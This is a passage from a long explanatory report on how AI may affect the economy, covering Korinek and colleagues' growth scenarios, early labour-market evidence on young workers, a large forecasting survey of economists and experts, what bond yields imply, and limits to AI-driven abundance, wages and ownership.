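The model includes almost no feedback from research. AI helps research only by making the economy richer, which enlarges research budgets, and even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent. The accelerating loops that Davidson and colleagues describe can't occur, so growth could be faster than the model allows. Anyone who expects AI to improve itself can partly correct for this by entering a larger productivity gain by hand.

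Catastrophes, financial crises and business cycles are also missing. Adding catastrophes could only make the range of outcomes worse. Politics could help or hurt workers. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions opposition to data centres and demands for a pause in AI development, which would reduce both the economic gain and the number of job losses.

Some economists who read the draft doubted a more basic assumption, that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. In the model, customers buy only a little more of a service when it gets cheaper. If legal advice became much cheaper and people bought several times as much of it, law firms might need more lawyers. Published estimates of how strongly demand responds to price fall on both sides of the level at which this would happen. On the other hand, the model probably understates how much pay displaced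 workers lose. It assumes that workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new group, but in the past, displaced workers who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also wanted to know which scenario fits ordinary people's views. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult put their questions to 10,980 American adults. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product. 52 percent expected AI to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then. 40 percent said AI would never make such a discovery.

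By 2030, the median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight tasks on a list that ranged from routine emails to Nobel-level science. The median answers were that people would use AI for 40 percent of what it could do, that it would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

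The 8.6 percent gain is calculated from survey answers and isn't a forecast Americans made, since nobody asked them about GDP. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for the calculation. The model's other inputs came from the substantial scenario, which helps explain why the results are close to that scenario's.

Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but their median answer for their own working hours was 27 percent. At the lower figure, AI would affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario. These workers may be overrating AI in general, or underrating how much of their own work it can do.

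### Early evidence from the labour market

The clearest sign of an effect so far concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

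Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) similarly found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find work.

Whether AI is the cause is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Rising interest rates are a popular alternative explanation, but the same team's *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) rejects it. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

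*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests the cause more directly. It links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, people who used chatbots earned and worked about the same as similar people who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The number of young people in exposed jobs also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, those workplaces would probably have cut back most.

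AI could still have reduced hiring in ways this result does not capture. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI. The comparison is also less clear because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did not encourage it. And the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI could do long tasks on its own. But timing can explain only part of the disagreement, because most of the American gap had already opened by July 2025. The Danish study is good evidence that early chatbots did not directly replace many workers at the firms that adopted them, but it provides little evidence about the effects of the AI agents of 2026.

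Broader measures still show little change. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with the payroll records, since a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in an occupation less exposed to AI isn't unemployed. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

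### Why quiet data fit both small and large futures

Calm figures do count against anyone who expected mass unemployment by 2026. They don't yet count against the extreme scenario, because all three scenarios start from the same place. If people do 1.4 percent of the economy's work with AI, the formula gives a TFP gain of less than half a percent, which is too small to see in national statistics. The model then has AI's reach and use follow S-shaped curves, which give these shares of all work done with AI:

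| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The same is true of the best-known warning about jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Nothing like that had happened by late 2026, but his forecast runs until 2030, and the extreme scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment falls within his range.

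Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Based on the table, use seems the best of these to look at first. By mid-2027, people would be doing more than twice as much of their work with AI in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The TFP gains would be only about 1.5 percent in the extreme scenario and 0.3 percent in the modest one, a difference that an ordinary recession could easily hide.

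## What economists, forecasters and financial markets expect

None of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 comes with a probability. One way to get probabilities is to ask economists or people with good forecasting records. Another is to look at bond prices, since investors who misjudge the future lose money. The economists in the largest recent survey expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but economic growth to stay close to its recent rate. Bond prices are much harder to interpret.

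### A survey with three levels of AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts were paid $100 an hour, but only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to compensate. Economists willing to spend a working day on the survey may also take AI more seriously than those who ignored the invitation, and weighting can't correct for that.

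Every respondent gave a probability for each of three descriptions of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people could at the time of the survey.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Quick improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
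| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, faster than most people |
| Economists' probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts' | 38% | 46% | 16% |
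| Superforecasters' | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public's | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The four groups are surprisingly close. AI experts give the rapid scenario only two points more than economists do.

### Growth, work and wealth in 2030 and 2050

People then forecast the American economy twice, once taking everything into account and once assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives each group's median. Growth is the average yearly rate over the five years before the date, and participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. When the survey began, growth was averaging 2.4 percent, participation was about 62 percent, and the richest tenth of households held 71 percent of wealth.

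| | 2030 overall | 2030 if rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth: AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Growth: superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Growth: public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Participation: economists | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Participation: AI experts | 61% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
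| Participation: superforecasters | 62% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Participation: public | 62% | 61% | 60% | 58% |
| Richest tenth's wealth: economists | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Richest tenth's wealth: AI experts | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Richest tenth's wealth: superforecasters | 72% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Richest tenth's wealth: public | 72% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are near 2 percent, but growth at that rate would hardly be transformative. Even their forecast for 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, 3.5 percent, is below the 4.1 percent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

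Their forecast for work is more dramatic, with labour force participation falling seven points, from 62 to 55 percent. About three points of that fall would happen even if AI progress were slow, mainly because the population is ageing. The other four points amount to roughly 10 million people. Economists still expect unemployment of only 6 percent in this case, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. They also expect the median household to earn about $100,000 in 2050, compared with $93,000 in their overall forecast (both in 2023 dollars), even though wealth would become more concentrated.

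The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist thought there was an 80 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 percent, and the same chance that participation would be between 45.5 and 61 percent.

When economists explained why such capable AI would change growth so little, they most often mentioned the long delays before electricity and computers raised productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. People with the highest growth forecasts tended to write about scientific breakthroughs instead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey.

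Two features of the survey may make the growth forecasts understate how much change respondents expect. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey page displayed past growth rates prominently, which could have pulled answers towards them. The growth questions also cover only 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049. The first period ends before the AI in the rapid scenario has to exist, and the questions would miss a boom in the 2030s that faded by 2045.

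### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to growth. The lowest is Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is 0.15, and Goldman Sachs's is 1.5. The two highest are about 18, from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30, from Epoch AI's GATE. Moll and Imas cite the collection as evidence that AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth.

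No estimate in the list falls between 2.8 and 18. The two higher estimates come from models in which AI learns to do most or all human work within about two decades. Most of the lower ones start from what AI could do when they were made. The higher figures aren't quite forecasts. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

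Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, similarly think that estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. The economists' median forecasts for growth to 2030 are 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. An economist who held these median forecasts and switched from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by 1.3 points. The economists' forecasts vary by more than that even when they all assume rapid progress, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

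The full calculation uses variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are. Total variance is the average variance within each scenario plus the variance between the scenarios' averages. Karger and colleagues then divide each part into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement between economists.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
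|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own predictions, rather than from disagreement among them. Their disagreements are overwhelmingly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

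The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so disagreement about which of those two is coming is counted in the second row. That can't explain the whole result, because disagreement within the rapid scenario alone contributes 5.6 of the 16.1 points, nearly twenty times the figure in the last row. The rapid scenario's lack of an upper limit is a more serious problem. One economist may imagine AI slightly better than the best professionals while another imagines AI far beyond them, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this could weaken their result, but judge from the written answers that the effect is probably small.

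A second survey gives them some support. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey, yet the median forecast for growth to 2030 was still 2.5 percent. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

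Cunningham may be right about published models but wrong about the people in the survey. In a later draft, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. He now thinks this might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. Some of the surveyed economists may likewise have put a probability on rapid progress without thinking through what it would mean. But AI experts have had more reason to think about it, and their median forecast for 2050 is still 5.3 percent, far closer to the economists' 3.5 percent than to 18 or 30 percent.

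### The scenarios and AI in late 2026

By December 2026, four years before the scenarios' date, AI had passed much of the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but real systems had clearly done better than that in mathematics. They also often finished day-long software jobs, which exceeded the slow scenario's standard but did not clearly meet the moderate one's. Physical abilities were further behind. Driverless taxis ran only in selected cities, while in even the moderate scenario they can go anywhere a person can drive.

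An economist answering the survey today should probably give slow AI progress a probability much lower than 39 percent, but this would barely change the growth forecast. Using the survey's numbers, ruling out slow progress and dividing its probability between the other two scenarios in proportion to their existing probabilities raises expected growth to 2030 from about 2.5 to 2.8 percent. Expecting fast AI progress is therefore not enough for these economists to forecast a boom, and they would also have to change their minds about how capable AI would affect the economy.

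### Which policies people support

The survey also asked about support for six policies, without tying it to any scenario. Economists most favoured job retraining, which 72 percent supported. It would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for training, for up to two years. Economists expected it to raise participation by one percentage point by 2030 if AI progress was rapid, and yearly growth by 0.2 points. Better unemployment insurance had 62 percent support, even though the median economist expected it to have no effect on either measure. A "Manhattan Project for AI", with federal spending of about $120 billion a year, had 56 percent support.

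Economists liked broader measures much less. Only 14 percent supported a guaranteed federal job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57 percent of the public, although economists expected it to raise participation more than any other policy on the list. Thirty-seven percent of economists and 48 percent of the public supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15 percent sales tax. Economists expected it to lower participation by two percentage points.

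The public's forecasts for growth and work are close to the economists', so different expectations can't explain much of this gap. The gap probably has more to do with what people want from policy, or how much they trust the government to run such programmes. Economists gave each of the six policies at most a 15 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026.

### How interest rates contain a forecast

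Long-term interest rates depend partly on what lenders and borrowers expect, because a person who lends money for 30 years has to consider what it will be worth to them when they get it back. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that transformative AI should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) whether it made everyone rich or killed everyone. They developed the argument later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

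Suppose that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A saver gives up a dollar now and gets 1 + *r* dollars in a year. Three things make the later money less attractive. People are impatient, at a rate *i*. They expect to be richer by a fraction *g*, so each dollar will matter less to them. And there is a probability *m* that they will be dead. The lowest real rate at which they will lend is given by:

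1 + *r* = (1 + *i*) × (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. If people expect 10 percent growth, it is 11 percent. If they expect 2 percent growth and an 8 percent chance that everyone will die within the year, it is 12 percent. In the last two cases, people would rather spend now, so fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, which pushes the rate up.

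Over 30 years, the same assumptions give these rates:

| What investors expect | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth throughout | 3.0% |
| 2% growth for 15 years, then 10% for 15 years | 7.0% |
| A 25% chance of that boom, otherwise 2% growth | 3.7% |
| 2% growth, with a 25% chance that everyone dies before the loan is repaid | 4.0% |

If investors were certain of a boom, the interest rate would be four percentage points higher, but a one-in-four chance of the same boom would add only 0.7 points. The rate depends on the average value of a future dollar across possible outcomes, and there is a three-in-four chance that no boom reduces that value. A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they may still give it a modest chance.

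Chow and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their rate data are now almost four years old, so applying the argument today requires the current yield on long-term inflation-protected bonds, which the US Treasury publishes every business day. A higher yield than in 2023 wouldn't by itself show that investors had come to expect transformative AI, because heavy government borrowing can also raise real rates.

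### What happens to bonds when new models come out

Looking at how rates change when investors get news about AI avoids part of this problem. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases by four leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term government bonds, including inflation-protected ones, fell and stayed lower for weeks, although on the simple theory signs of faster AI progress should raise them. Their earlier article on releases in 2023 and 2024, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), put the typical fall at more than 0.1 percentage points.

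Andrews and Farboodi offered three possible explanations in a 2025 version of the paper, quoted by the blog himaginary (2025). Investors might expect consumption to grow more slowly, feel less certain about its growth, or think extreme outcomes, good or bad, have become less likely. Disappointment with the new models could account for the first and third. That explanation is less convincing, though, because the 2026 version finds that the falls came mostly around releases that counted as good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast.

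Greater uncertainty can lower interest rates even when people expect to be richer on average. Suppose a worker who earns $60,000 thinks AI is equally likely to double or halve that income. The worker's average expected income is $75,000, 25 percent more than now. But an extra dollar would be worth half as much to the worker if income doubled and twice as much if it halved, so on average it would be worth 25 percent more than now. The worker should therefore save more and accept a lower interest rate.

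The investment firm PIMCO also thinks AI could lower real rates for a while by making people save as a precaution. It adds that investors may accept lower yields on government debt if they expect AI to improve government finances. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, likewise question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. The release-day evidence suggests that bond investors pay attention to AI, but the direction in which yields moved doesn't show whether they expect AI to make people richer.

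### Why bond prices are a weak guide to AI

Perhaps few investors have a view on transformative AI, and those who do have weak reasons to bet on it. A fund manager who expects explosive growth in the 2040s could bet against long-term bonds today, but might lose money and clients for years. If the boom came, the winnings would matter less because everyone would already be rich, as with Moll's bet, and nobody could collect them if everyone died. The manager could profit earlier if other investors changed their minds and rates rose, but that requires predicting those investors' opinions as well as the technology.

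Central banks, inflation and ageing populations also move long-term rates, often by more than 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi found significant falls even with statistical tests suited to small samples, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. But thirty releases is a small sample, and other economic news came out in the same weeks.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges the theory itself, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that richer people get less out of each extra dollar. But if AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life and are expensive at first, a dollar saved today could be worth more later, even to someone much richer. People who expected this would save more, and interest rates might fall.

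Bond prices also can't show whether the surveyed economists are right. Under the formula, a 14 percent chance of one extra point of growth a year would raise the 30-year rate by only about 0.1 points, which is no bigger than the typical fall around a single model release.

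## Abundance: how fast progress could change life, and its limits

Most of the surveyed economists expect fairly ordinary growth even if AI improves rapidly. People who expect much faster growth tend to talk about technology instead of GDP. They think AI could produce a century of progress in about ten years, including cures for most diseases and much cheaper energy and goods. How much of this would reach ordinary people depends partly on physical limits and on who owns the machines.

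### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrive by 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months, and the first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

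If history moved ten times faster, trouble would come from the things that kept their old pace, such as human thought, debate and terms of office. Calvin Coolidge, who began a four-year term as American president in March 1925, would have left office in the world of 1965, with nuclear missiles, satellites and the contraceptive pill. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

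The argument that AI could cause such a speed-up goes as follows:

1. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year.
2. The amount of work AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper and companies install 2.5 times as much computing power.
3. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort grows at close to the AI rate.
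4. Ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work, so a century of progress in a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end. That is roughly one doubling a year.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, training runs can't get any larger, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Because research also needs laboratories and experiments, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousand times smaller than the growth in this scenario.

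That allowance is the weakest part of the argument, because it helps only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. Even if the thinking took no time, the drug would still take six years. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to cut the waiting to one year.

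MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could put millions of years' worth of thought into choosing the best experiments, and replace some of them with simulations. They also point out that progress is an average across fields, so there could be a century's worth of it even if medicine did not advance. The headline figure could then be right without bringing much of what people hope for from it. The examples of AI research that Genewein and colleagues list do come mostly from mathematics and software, where research doesn't have to wait for biological processes such as cell division.

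### Medicine and lifespan

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) makes the best-known case for rapid medical progress. He runs a company that sells AI, but he also used to work in biology. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years.

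Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or method that many laboratories can use. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei therefore thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast, but he doubts that they could make them a hundred times as fast, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

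This is a good argument about discoveries, but patients also have to wait for clinical trials. Amodei says that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics support this. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 ÷ *d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. A trial of a weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a trial of a strong one with a *d* of 0.8 needs about 25.

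A small trial can miss a rare side effect, though. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Small trials aren't always short, either. Regulators could approve the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because volunteers were catching the disease often. Testing a drug against ageing could take decades, unless researchers find a measurement that reliably predicts how long someone will live. Amodei guesses that such a measurement may be the most important thing still missing.

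Amodei's list of likely gains includes the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, a 95 percent reduction in cancer, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of 150 years. The lifespan prediction is the least well supported. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but he acknowledges that much of that gain came from preventing early deaths. If three in ten children die at age 1 and everyone else lives to 65, life expectancy is about 46. If those children also live to 65, life expectancy rises to 65, but still nobody lives past that age.

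Curing diseases one by one wouldn't get people to 150 either. Muehlhauser estimated that a universal cancer cure would add less than three years of life. Almost all of the gain would have to come from slowing ageing, and Genewein and colleagues warn that even superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing. Amodei's best evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. The same gain in people would extend an 80-year life to between 100 and 120 years.

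### Robots that build robots

Cheap physical goods depend on machines that can make more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once robots can replace factory workers, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. Robots were still far from able to do this in 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

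Cost is the other obstacle, and they hope robot prices will fall the way solar panel prices did. Solar panel prices fell more than 200-fold while total installed capacity grew 100,000-fold, a drop of about 27 percent for each doubling of capacity. At the same rate, a $100,000 robot would cost about $4,000 after total production doubled ten times. But robots, unlike solar panels, have many moving parts that wear out, so their price may fall more slowly.

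Energy and land would limit the doubling on Earth. A hundredfold increase in energy use is less than seven doublings. Supplying that much energy with today's solar panels would require an area roughly the size of Africa. Fusion power would need far less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A hundred times today's energy use would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If industry kept doubling after that, much of it would have to move into space.

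Steve Newman's Ceres scenario, from Second Thoughts, starts with industry already in space. Ten thousand robots become ten trillion through ten yearly doublings followed by twenty half-yearly ones. Because the last year includes two doublings, three-quarters of the final total are built in that year. Ten trillion AI systems work on research alongside the robots, making the total research effort about a million times humanity's.

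Ceres has enough material for this. If each robot and its share of the equipment weighs 100 tonnes, the machines of 2075 would contain about a thousandth of the asteroid's mass. If they kept doubling every six months, they would use up the rest in just under five years. Energy is a tighter limit. All the sunlight falling on Ceres comes to about 12 watts per robot, roughly what a bright LED bulb uses, so the scenario needs the fusion power that Newman assumes.

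Newman chose an asteroid partly because it has no permit requirements and no workers to displace. But the robots would have to make every part themselves, including computer chips. If even 1 percent of their weight had to come from Earth, shipments would also have to double every six months, and the last six months would require hundreds of times as much cargo as the world's ships carry in a year. The owners would still live on Earth, where a government could stop the launch.

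### AI systems as a new population

Amodei describes advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of one model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, figures he repeated in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If a million copies worked around the clock at ten times human speed, they would do as much work as about 44 million people each working about 2,000 hours a year. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's count, the world has only about ten million researchers.

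This population could grow extremely fast. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends last another decade, developers will be able to run ten billion copies for every one they can run now. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, AI work that now costs a billion dollars would cost less than $1,000 ten years later. But better models may need much more computing power, which would offset some of the savings.

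A million copies of one model also share its blind spots, so they are less useful than a million different experts. Someone has to check their work, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human checking is the bottleneck to growth. If companies use AI to produce far more work than people can check, some of it will only look valuable.

AI systems might also have interests. Nobody knows whether they could be conscious, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect business incentives to confuse the question. Companies can profit from AI companions that seem to have feelings, but they can avoid awkward demands by training AI to deny having any. An economy that gives people everything they want could still be terrible if some of these systems can suffer.

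### What stays scarce

Cheap AI labour wouldn't make everything plentiful. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that energy, land, minerals, human attention and care could remain scarce, as could positional goods, which people value partly because others lack them. Suppose a hundred families want the ten houses on a beach. If every family becomes ten times richer, the same ten families will probably live there and pay ten times as much.

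Ordinary housing has a milder version of this problem. If land makes up half the price of a house, free construction cuts the price by half at most, and richer buyers may then bid up the land. Local rules can also stop construction altogether, however good the engineering. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less effect than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears.

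### When wages rise, stall or collapse

People also need an income to buy what the machines produce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes workers into the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do, which eventually lowers their pay. Investment in more machines makes the remaining human work more valuable.

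The table applies their model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In this version, one unit of capital does as much as one worker at any task machines can do, and workers earn a wage of 1 with no automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 units of capital per worker | Wage with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 31 |
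| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With 10 units of capital, wages peak when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks and fall almost back to where they started by 90 percent. With 100 units, wages are still very high at 90 percent. At 100 percent, extra capital no longer keeps wages high, because no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to use a machine instead.

Wages can rise forever if enough difficult tasks always remain for people. If AI automates many tasks quickly but then can't automate the rest, wages collapse but recover once investment catches up. If machines learn to do everything, wages collapse and stay low, even though the economy grows about ten times as fast as usual in Korinek and Suh's simulations. A shortage of minerals could make output stagnate too. Faster technological progress would help, because it makes people as well as machines more productive. Societies could also keep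 wages up by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, seems to disagree about the collapse. He finds that workers' total wages can't be lower after AGI than before it, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. But "before" in his model means an economy with human skills and no computing power, like the top row of the table. Workers today earn far more than they could without machines, so their wages could fall a great deal and still be above his minimum. Restrepo also accepts that the guarantee fails if production needs other scarce inputs, such as land, because the AGI economy would compete for them.

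In Restrepo's model, each person eventually earns at most what it would cost to do their work with computers, so labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. He cites estimates that a brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the capacity of all the AI chips of 2025 at about 10²² calculations a second, so eight billion people can do 8,000 to 800,000 times as much. If chip capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match humanity's in 10 to 15 years, and labour's share would then be about half. Five years later, that share would be 1 percent.

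These dates are illustrative and assume that AI needs as many calculations as a brain and that machines can already do all essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* challenges the second assumption, because tasks that people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, can take machines an enormous amount of computation. If some essential physical work stays too expensive to automate, workers could keep a significant share of income for a long time.

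### Who owns the output

Workers wouldn't necessarily become poor if labour's share of income became tiny. If output grew a hundredfold while that share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, workers would earn two-thirds more than before, although almost all of the new income would go to the owners of the machines. A 10 percent tax on the owners' income would raise more than sixteen times what all workers earned at the start.

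In a world this rich, ending poverty would be cheap, but getting the owners of capital to share would be hard. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns widely. Both need a government that can make the owners pay, which may be difficult if economic power also brings political power. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people without capital would have little chance of catching up through hard work. Wealth is already much more unequal than income.

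National schemes would also leave out most of the world, because American companies own much of the computing power. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei's "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in five to ten years. At that rate, incomes would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so catching up to China's present level would take the full ten. Reaching today's American level would take twenty years.

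He is more hopeful about health, and thinks perhaps half of the medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. That seems more plausible than the growth figure, because a vaccine can work in a country where bad roads and a corrupt government would usually keep a modern economy from working.

### What people would live for

In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do with their lives if the benefits did reach everyone and no work were needed. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since people could still raise children, exercise and learn. Bostrom also imagines technology so advanced that even these activities would have no practical purpose. A pill could keep people as fit as exercise does, and a robot might look after a child better than the parents.

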